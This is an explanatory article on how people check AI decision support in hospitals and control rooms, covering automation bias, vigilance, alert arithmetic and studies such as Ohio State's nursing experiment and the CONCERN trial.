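# Designing interfaces and workflows that let people check AI decision support in nursing, recruiting and traffic management

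## What a person needs in order to check an AI output

Decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, a ranking, an alert or a proposed action and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are getting worse, recruiters use it to sort applicants, and control rooms use it to find conflicts between aircraft or trains. The software makes mistakes, so organisations usually put someone in charge of checking it. This assigned task, called human oversight, is to monitor an AI system's outputs and intervene when they are wrong or harmful. The person who does it is the overseer, whatever their job title. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

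Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward opens a patient's record and sees a score giving a 70% risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next twelve hours. The nurse has about thirty seconds before the next task to notice the score, work out whether it fits the patient, and either act on it (call a doctor, repeat the measurements) or leave it. Any of these steps can fail even if the others go well. The score may rest on a blood pressure reading from a loose cuff, with no sign of the problem on the screen. The nurse may know about the cuff but have no way to correct the entry. Or the nurse may have seen forty scores since the morning and no longer really read them.

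*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires an overseer with the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that runs by itself and intervenes only when necessary. A recruiter who signs off every rejection before it takes effect is in the loop, and an operator who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles is on the loop. Approving every output takes time on every case, and the online guide *Human Agency and Oversight* calls intervention in every decision cycle "neither possible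 nor desirable" in many settings. Monitoring saves that time, but the overseer has to spot the occasional case that needs a person. The nurse does some of both, making a decision about each patient and monitoring a list of scores that updates by itself.

Even when a person makes the final decision, it is in effect automated if they accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions.

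### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to lower the risk.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does not work, or if the workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default. Poland's employment offices came close to the second case between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal authority to change the category. The EDPS reports that advisers had too many cases and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

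Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. The nurse has to know that a loose cuff produces a false reading and that the score uses that reading, but does not have to understand the model's mathematics.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive to the task. Sleep deprivation and badly designed jobs both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. American accident investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's system, which did too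 little to make sure the driver was watching the road.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone's interests. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) matched welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

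On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an organisation that gives the nurse no way to correct a bad score cannot fairly blame the nurse for the result. The definitions use words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which are deliberately vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts of control. The conditions therefore work well as a checklist but poorly as a measure.

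Sterz and colleagues also discuss sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, five of which are features of the technical design. The table below applies most of them to the nurse.

| Condition | What it means for the nurse | Design features that help | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can correct an entry, disregard the score or get a doctor to come | Ways to intervene; an adjustable system | Training and expertise help; time pressure hurts |
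| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the patient and the score to see whether they fit | An adjustable display; explanations; readable inputs and outputs; a preselection of cases to review | Training, expertise and independent thinking help; exhaustion, automation bias and time pressure hurt |
| Self-control | Is awake and undistracted enough to attend and act | None | Training, motivation and good job design help; exhaustion and automation bias hurt |
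| Fitting intentions | Wants the patient to be safe more than the task list to be empty | None | Training and motivation help; role conflicts hurt; accountability can do either |

In this classification, none of the design features affects self-control or intentions. The classification is based on reasoning about earlier research, not on measured effects, and it probably separates design from environment too sharply. It counts independent thinking as part of the environment, yet software can prompt such thinking by withholding its advice until the person has recorded their own judgment. Accountability also works through the interface. If a designer requires overseers to fill in a report after every override but not after an acceptance, they may let a doubtful output pass.

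Much of the design effort has gone into explanations, meaning information shown with an output about what went into it or what would change it. A nurse might see the three readings that raised the score most, or a note that the score would fall by half if the breathing rate were normal (a counterfactual explanation). Both concern a single output, while a global explanation describes how the system weighs its inputs in general. Any of these can help with epistemic access. But a list with blood pressure at the top does not reveal that the cuff was loose, and the EDPS warns that explanations clarify routine cases while leaving people overconfident in unusual ones. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written cases and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily readable explanation. Even a perfect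 explanation does not give a person the authority to act. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a small review of twelve articles on safety-critical systems, therefore treats oversight as a step beyond transparency.

### Attention, rare errors and automation bias

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events as a monitoring task goes on. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by having people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. In three early experiments with about 30 signals an hour, detection fell within two hours from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect in Mackworth's studies. A half-hour break, a telephone call or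 feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes had a similar effect.

People are worse at detecting targets when they are rare. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of trials with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were rare, people caught a smaller proportion of them and also raised fewer false alarms. One explanation is that observers first overestimate how common targets are, then reduce their reports to match the true rate. Someone overseeing an AI system that is wrong once in fifty outputs is at the 2% end of that range. These findings may not fully apply to a nurse on a ward, who moves about, talks and handles equipment, and Klein and Feltmate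 themselves find many of the laboratory tasks somewhat unrealistic.

Researchers still disagree about what declines during a watch. In signal detection theory, an observer has a sensitivity (how different targets and non-targets look to them) and a criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target). Some experiments show sensitivity falling. Others show only a stricter criterion, so that people report fewer real targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Observers may also look away or think about something else for part of the time. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover every situation, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

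Automation bias, which has a different source, means following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS summarises, shows the first form. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI suggestion for the standard category of suspicion. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. The nurse would show the second form if a low score on the screen led them to walk past a patient who looks grey and breathless.

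If a system is nearly always right, it is reasonable for people to attend to something else, and every week without a bad outcome reinforces the habit. Sterz and colleagues borrow the term "learned carelessness" for the result. People who see the advice first also tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Overreliance is the broader term for accepting wrong AI outputs for any reason, and one reason may simply be a lack of time. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a side task before they could take over the vehicle. The nurse's task is different, but a delay that long would use up nearly all the time available to read the chart.

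Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave operators to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs. But operators cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, they lose manual skill through lack of practice, and they have to step in when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, found that the same problems apply to AI and that learning systems add new ones. People cannot easily see what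 such a system has learned or where its training data were thin, it may change after they have got used to it, and its fluent language makes its reliability harder to judge. Endsley also restates the "automation conundrum", that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

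Checking an AI output can do harm as well as good, because an overseer who rejects a correct output creates a new error.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and an overseer reviews them all. The overseer rejects 60% of the wrong outputs (the catch rate) and 4% of the correct ones (the false override rate). The overseer therefore catches 30 errors and misses 20, but also turns 38 of the 950 correct outputs into errors. That leaves 58 errors, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed the outputs. With a false override rate of 2%, the overseer would add only 19 errors, and review would reduce the total from 50 to 39.

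The general condition is short. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. After review the share of errors is *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*), which is smaller than *e* exactly when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The catch rate times the error share must exceed the false override rate times the correct share. In the example, the first product is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the break-even false override rate is 0.03 / 0.95, or about 3.2%.

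The calculation assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always makes it wrong. That is true by definition for a yes-or-no output, but it is optimistic for a treatment plan or a ranking of fifty applicants, because an overseer may rightly reject the AI's answer and replace it with another wrong one. The calculation also counts all errors alike. If each of the AI's own errors is a missed deterioration and each error introduced by an override is a needless call to a doctor, the hospital may well accept 38 needless calls to prevent 30 missed deteriorations.

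The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI's errors fall from 50 to 10 in 1,000, the overseer with a 60% catch rate and a 2% false override rate removes 6 errors and adds about 20, which raises the total from 10 to about 24. These rates may change as the AI improves. Overseers may override less as they come to trust the system, but the research on rare targets suggests that their catch rate would then fall as well.

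*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones. It is the catch rate minus the false override rate, after each is converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. For rates of 60% and 4%, d′ is about 2.0. An overseer with the same d′ who demands more evidence before rejecting an output could have a catch rate of 48% and a false override rate of 2%. That overseer leaves 26 errors and adds 19, for a total of 45. The overseer who did harm could therefore do some good by overriding less often, without getting any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Getting down to 39 errors does require getting better at that, for instance through better information on the screen.

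*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, gives the example of a hospital system called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases and is checked by doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors override DocBot whenever they disagree with it, the final answer is always their own, and errors double from 100 to 200 in every 1,000 cases. They can improve on DocBot only if they can tell when to override it. This may be possible, since a doctor in the room can see things that are missing from the data.

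How often overseers agree with a system reveals little about how well they catch its errors. An audit mentioned by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, a perfect overseer agrees with it 95% of the time, but so does an overseer who rejects 50 correct outputs in 1,000 and catches no errors. Telling them apart requires cases with a known right answer, and agreement has to be counted separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

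### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Even when the software performs well, most of its alerts can be false if few patients deteriorate. Suppose a ward system watches 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. It flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate (its sensitivity, a term that has a different meaning in signal detection theory) and 10% of those who do not (its false alarm rate). The nurses get 16 true alerts and, from the other 980 patients, 98 false ones. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, is 16 out of 114, or 14%.

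A nurse who answers every alert therefore finds nothing wrong six times out of seven. Alert fatigue starts this way, with people responding more slowly or more weakly after many alerts that needed no action. Catching all 20 patients at the same false alarm rate would raise the positive predictive value to only 17%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 2% would raise it to 45%, with about 20 false alerts beside the 16 true ones. However, the usual way to cut false alarms is to set a higher alert threshold, which also misses more of the patients who deteriorate.

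Patients who trigger no alert are also a problem. In the original example there are 886 of them, and 4 will deteriorate. A nurse who assumes that none of them will deteriorate will be right about more than 99% of them, but will miss those 4 unless something other than the software draws attention to them.

The positive predictive value also depends on how many patients deteriorate on the unit where the system runs. If 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two alerts in three are real. A hospital that tests a system in intensive care and then installs it on general wards, where fewer patients deteriorate, should expect a much smaller share of alerts to be real.

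## Nurses judging intensive-care patients with AI predictions

The calculations above assumed the overseer's catch rate. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study how people work with machines at Ohio State University, measured how much correct and incorrect AI predictions change nurses' judgments. Their experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, and they describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

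The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients with an emergency and low ratings for the others.

Ohio State University's press release *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes four conditions, all of which showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The first had no AI. The second added a solid red bar showing the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. The third added AI annotations marking the data that mattered for the patient's condition, and the fourth combined the prediction with the annotations. Unlike the nurse with the loose cuff, these participants could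 check a wrong prediction against patient data on the same screen.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change this. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to the press release, performance fell sharply even when the annotations did not support the wrong prediction, and Rayo said the red bar "swept everything else away".

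The change in concern is expressed as a percentage of how well nurses separated emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, so it can fall by more than 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses working without AI give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% decline closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% decline makes the gap −0.6, meaning nurses worry slightly more about the patients who are not emergencies. On this reading, the most misleading predictions left participants either barely able to tell the two groups apart or ranking them slightly the wrong way round.

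### Why the nurses' own strengths did not help

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so the two together could in principle have done better than either alone. But when nurses saw a misleading prediction for one of these easy cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

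This can happen when people average their own view with the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first view and the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Suppose a nurse gives every prediction a weight of 0.5. For one emergency patient, the nurse's own rating is 9 and the prediction corresponds to a 1, so the final rating is 5. For another emergency patient, the nurse's rating is 4 and the prediction corresponds to a 10, so the final rating is 7. Averaging makes the first rating worse and the second better. To avoid the harm and keep the benefit, the nurse would have to know which prediction was wrong.

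In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The AI's estimate had a weight near one half, meaning it influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. The experts improved overall, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice.

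Morey, Rayo and Woods report follow-on analyses suggesting that their participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. They conclude that the AI changed how nurses thought about the patient, and that the nurses were neither making too little effort nor consciously leaving the judgment to the AI. This is plausible, but someone who barely looks at the chart will also fail to recognise a wrong prediction. The condition with annotations alone may be better evidence, because it shifted nurses' ratings in a similar way without giving them a verdict to defer to.

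### Joint testing, and what an average hides

Joint testing measures the person and the AI together, separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. The Ohio State group has been developing a version called joint activity testing since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe its central idea as measuring the joint performance of people and machine as the challenge increases. The procedure below is a rough outline combined from the group's descriptions.

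1. Recruit people who would actually use the tool, and collect realistic cases that include some where the AI does well, some where it struggles and some where it fails.
2. Choose a measure of performance and a measure of challenge. In the nursing study, performance was how well concern ratings separated emergencies from other cases, and the challenge grew as the predictions became more misleading.
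3. Have the participants judge cases without the AI and with each version of it.
4. Plot performance against challenge and look for the point where it collapses.
5. Report the results for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, and use them to decide whether to accept the tool, reject it or invest in improving it.

The researchers warn against just patching the failures found in a test, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather designers help staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

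The fifth step matters because of simple arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose that nurses perform 60% better with every correct prediction and 110% worse with every misleading one, roughly the two extremes in the study.

| Share of predictions that mislead | Average change in performance |
|---|---|
| 2% | 57% better |
| 10% | 43% better |
| 20% | 26% better |
| 35% | About the same |

With 10% misleading predictions, the average is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110 = 43. A hospital that saw only this number would probably buy the system, although in one case out of ten its nurses could no longer tell who was in danger. The average stays positive until more than a third of the predictions are misleading. Real predictions fall between the two extremes, so the exact numbers matter little, but an average will hide the nurses' failure on misleading predictions whenever such predictions are rare.

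Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, found a real average of this kind. They asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture, first without AI and then with recommendations that were sometimes wrong. Overall, introducing the AI had no clear effect. Underneath, correct recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, and incorrect ones lowered accuracy. (Ten times the odds would take someone from 50% correct to about 91%.)

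The developers of joint testing say it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and it takes expertise to plan. They hope to use the plotted curve to predict how people and machine will cope with situations outside the test, which is a much stronger claim than reporting what happened in it. An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive". The simpler recommendation, to separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, does not depend on such predictions.

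### How far the nursing result carries

Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training who took part through a course activity. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to say much about licensed nurses as a group. A less obvious weakness is that all of the roughly 4,600 judgments, ten from each of 462 participants, were about the same small set of patients. The study can therefore measure precisely how people responded to those patients, but it may be a poor guide to how large the effect would be with others.

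Participants in the Ohio State study also could not look at the patient's colour, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague, any of which might have exposed a misleading prediction. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four hospital units rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale, at the start of the shift and whenever their worry changed. They found that worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours, and they point out that models built on the electronic record may miss information that nurses have.

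Real work could also make the problem worse. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit on half of the images. Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon correct judgments more often, but they relied more on the AI and their resulting errors were larger. Nurses on a ward also face alerts and interruptions. The fall measured in the Ohio State study could therefore be larger or smaller in real work. Participants only rated their concern, so the study doesn't show how often a changed rating would have changed what a nurse did.

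### Nurses with language-model advice

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested a different kind of advice, a written diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel and gave each 21 short fictional cases. GPT-4, an older language model, drafted the cases and the advice, and the researchers deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

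The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (a catch rate of 50%) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (the false override rate), which gives a d′ of about 1.0. At these rates, review removes more errors than it adds only if the AI is wrong more than about 25% of the time. This AI was wrong 52% of the time, so the participants did improve on it. If they reviewed a system that was wrong in 5% of cases at the same rates, they would catch 25 errors in every 1,000 outputs and add about 156. Both rates would probably be lower with errors that rare, as in the experiments on rare targets.

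Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, even before they received feedback on the case, but they often did not reject them. A hospital survey showing that nurses trust bad advice less would therefore not establish that they reject it.

The experiment was a small pilot, and the researchers did not verify the participants' credentials. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers from this group as rejections. Without those answers, the false override rate is 13%, and the AI would have to be wrong about 21% of the time for review to help. The participants also never judged the cases without the AI's advice. Some may have accepted wrong advice because they did not know the diagnosis, which is plausible when nurses judge diagnoses in written cases.

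A supporting source can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's answer and its citations. They resisted 92% of wrong advice when they judged that no cited source supported it, but 35% when they judged that at least one did. They adopted 34% of correct advice when they saw no supporting source and 77% when they saw at least one. Since the physicians themselves decided whether a source supported the answer, some may have seen support because they already agreed with the answer.

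### Whether experience protects

The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier is the best-known test of whether experienced professionals are safer from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, used a simulated AI system that was right on the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

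| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a visible difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists would have read the same images alone. The system was also wrong on 30% of images, which makes it unlike one a hospital would buy. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) counts this experiment among the single or design-limited studies that leave the size and duration of such effects open. The review also covers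 a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

A newer simulation found that experience gave much stronger protection against wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among first- to third-year residents, but barely changed among fourth- and fifth-year residents (90.7% and 89.3%).

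The difference probably lies in the task, since it would be surprising if five years of training protected people better than fifteen years of practice. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so a trained reader could see that they did not fit the report. The radiologists in Cologne had to find the evidence in the image themselves. All the senior residents had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the comparison may reflect skill at this task more than years of work.

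The evidence for nurses is thinner. Kücking and colleagues found that longer work experience was associated with higher accuracy (an odds ratio of 1.89), as was good performance without AI. This result concerns accuracy in general and does not show that experienced staff are better at resisting wrong advice. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites it as evidence of such resistance when building a simulation of nurses. Tajima assumes the effect of experience and takes the data on reliance from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates, so the simulation cannot establish whether experience helps nurses resist wrong advice. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that people with more than ten years of experience distinguished more sharply between right and wrong recommendations, but only in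 their trust ratings. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes.

Experienced people may also just reject more advice, which helps only when the advice is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI recommendation. When it contradicted their first diagnosis, professors rejected it in 34% of cases and junior residents in 20%. After rejecting it, the professors were correct in 11 of 26 cases and the junior residents in 8 of 48. The professors were better at choosing when to disagree, but most of their rejections still ended in a wrong diagnosis.

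## Alerts on hospital wards and in traffic control rooms

Every alert takes attention away from some other task, even when it is false. To compare alert systems, let *p* be the positive predictive value, *B* the benefit of responding to a real alert and *C* the cost of checking one. On average, a check is worth making when

*p* × *B* > *C*

If one alert in five is real, the benefit of a real alert has to be more than five times the burden of a check, and if one in 150 is real, more than 150 times. Who receives the alert affects both the benefit and the burden. A real alert is more useful to a doctor who can change the treatment than to a colleague who first has to find a doctor, but an alert sent to ten people may be checked ten times. The formula leaves out alert fatigue because it treats each alert separately.

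### Stanford's shared alert

Stanford Hospital sends its deterioration alerts to both the patient's nurse and physician and asks them to confer. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated this arrangement on four general wards. The hospital uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model that combines 31 measures from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the nurse and physician both received an alert with instructions to hold a short structured meeting, so the nurse did not have to persuade the physician to come and discuss the score. In the meeting, they were to go through a checklist of possible reasons for the deterioration and consider preventive action, but the instructions did not require any particular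 step.

The hospital chose the threshold of 65 after testing the model on 6,232 of its own patients. At that score, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity were both about 20%, so about four in five alerts were false and the model missed about four in five of the events it was supposed to predict. About 8% of patients reached the threshold during the study, or one new patient every two or three days on each ward. A nurse and a doctor can probably find time to meet that often, even if most of the meetings turn out to be unnecessary.

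Patients who trigger an alert are sicker than those who do not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Gallo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second patient's team gets an alert. They fitted one line to the rate of bad outcomes below 65 and another to the rate above it, then measured the gap between the lines at 65. The study covered 9,938 patients, but the estimate comes from the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the cutoff.

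At the cutoff of 65, the intervention reduced the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The interval includes zero when the analysis includes patients more than nine points from the cutoff. Among patients whose teams did not receive the alerts, the risk did not change significantly at 65, which supports the study's design. The intervention did not significantly reduce deaths.

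The alert and the instruction to meet both began at a score of 65, so the gap measures their combined effect, and the model's own contribution is unknown. A hospital that buys the model and only displays the score cannot count on the same benefit. The result also applies only to patients near the cutoff. In addition, staff decide whether to make a rapid response call or transfer a patient to intensive care. After discussing a patient, a nurse and a doctor may feel able to manage without calling for help, which would lower the count of these events even if the patient was no better off.

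Hospitals often know little about how such models perform once installed. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*, cite a review of 14 deployed systems, only one of which had a reported accuracy after deployment. They say about 2% of US hospital admissions involve a deterioration, the same rate as in the earlier example of a ward system monitoring 1,000 patients.

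### A score without an interruption

The CONCERN early warning system, developed by a team led from Columbia University, warns the whole care team without interrupting anyone. Its name stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). Nurses often notice small changes, such as a paler face or a slower recovery after the patient turns over, and respond by taking extra measurements or writing extra comments. Colleagues rarely look at these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. CONCERN uses the pattern of extra recording to estimate the patient's risk. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which nurses and prescribers see when they log in. They can open the icon to see what produced the score.

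Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the CONCERN early warning system or continue with usual care (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and ran for a year at each of two health systems. The risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN after adjustment for differences between patients, and the average stay was 6.6 days, compared with 7.2 days under usual care. The trial later appeared in *Nature Medicine* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

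Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. Gallo and colleagues counted these transfers as bad outcomes, while Rossetti and colleagues think earlier transfers may have saved lives. An alert system is hard to judge by transfers alone because either reading can be right, depending on whether the patient could have stayed safely on the ward.

Some caution is needed in interpreting the trial's death figures because the analysis in the 2024 preprint followed each patient only until their first event. A patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer, not a death, so a rise in transfers could lower the recorded deaths without saving anyone. However, the raw figures show about 4 fewer recorded deaths and about 2 more transfers per 1,000 stays, so the extra transfers are too few to explain the whole difference.

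CONCERN depends on what nurses do, so it mainly alerts doctors to patients whom nurses are already worried about and is unlikely to flag others. A nurse who sees a green icon may also check the patient less often, which would make the icon more likely to stay green. A system based on vital signs has different weaknesses, so a hospital might reasonably want both.

### Nurses' views of alerts and explanations

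In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing colour-coded risk scores, task lists reordered by urgency and automatic text suggestions. Only about one nurse in five had received any formal introduction to these tools.

The researchers divided the nurses into an over-trusting group (26.8%), a balanced group (41.0%) and a resistant group (32.2%). Resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts and felt least safe raising concerns in their teams. Alert fatigue was most strongly associated with the intention to override. Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it, statistically accounted for part of this association. The link through moral distress was weaker among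 nurses who felt safer speaking up.

The survey measured intentions at a single point in time, and the researchers had no logs of how many alerts each nurse received or overrode. They therefore could not establish that alert fatigue causes overrides, or even that nurses override as often as they expect to. Some of the association probably comes from overlap between the questions, since the alert fatigue scale covers whether nurses dismiss alerts without fully reading them, and the override scale covers how likely they are to dismiss alerts in various scenarios.

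The group names also suggest more than the survey measured. The researchers formed the groups from scores for alert fatigue, moral distress, workload, team safety, resilience and sleep, without using the answers about trust, so the 26.8% is not the share of nurses who accept wrong alerts. A strong intention to override is not always a fault either. In one scenario, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and dismissing that alert may well be correct. Clej and colleagues conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate. The survey cannot really support that comparison because it did not measure the accuracy of the alerts.

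An explanation could make an alert easier to check. If the screen shows the breathing rate as the main reason for a warning, the nurse can count the patient's breaths again instead of reviewing the whole chart. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about such explanations. The participants saw a prototype, built on data from a Queensland hospital, that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind each prediction.

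Two methods of generating explanations gave different factors for the same patient. In one case, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while none of the second method's factors did. The clinicians were not very concerned about such differences as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar cases, and some thought junior staff needed them more. They expected explanations to matter less once they had found a tool useful in practice.

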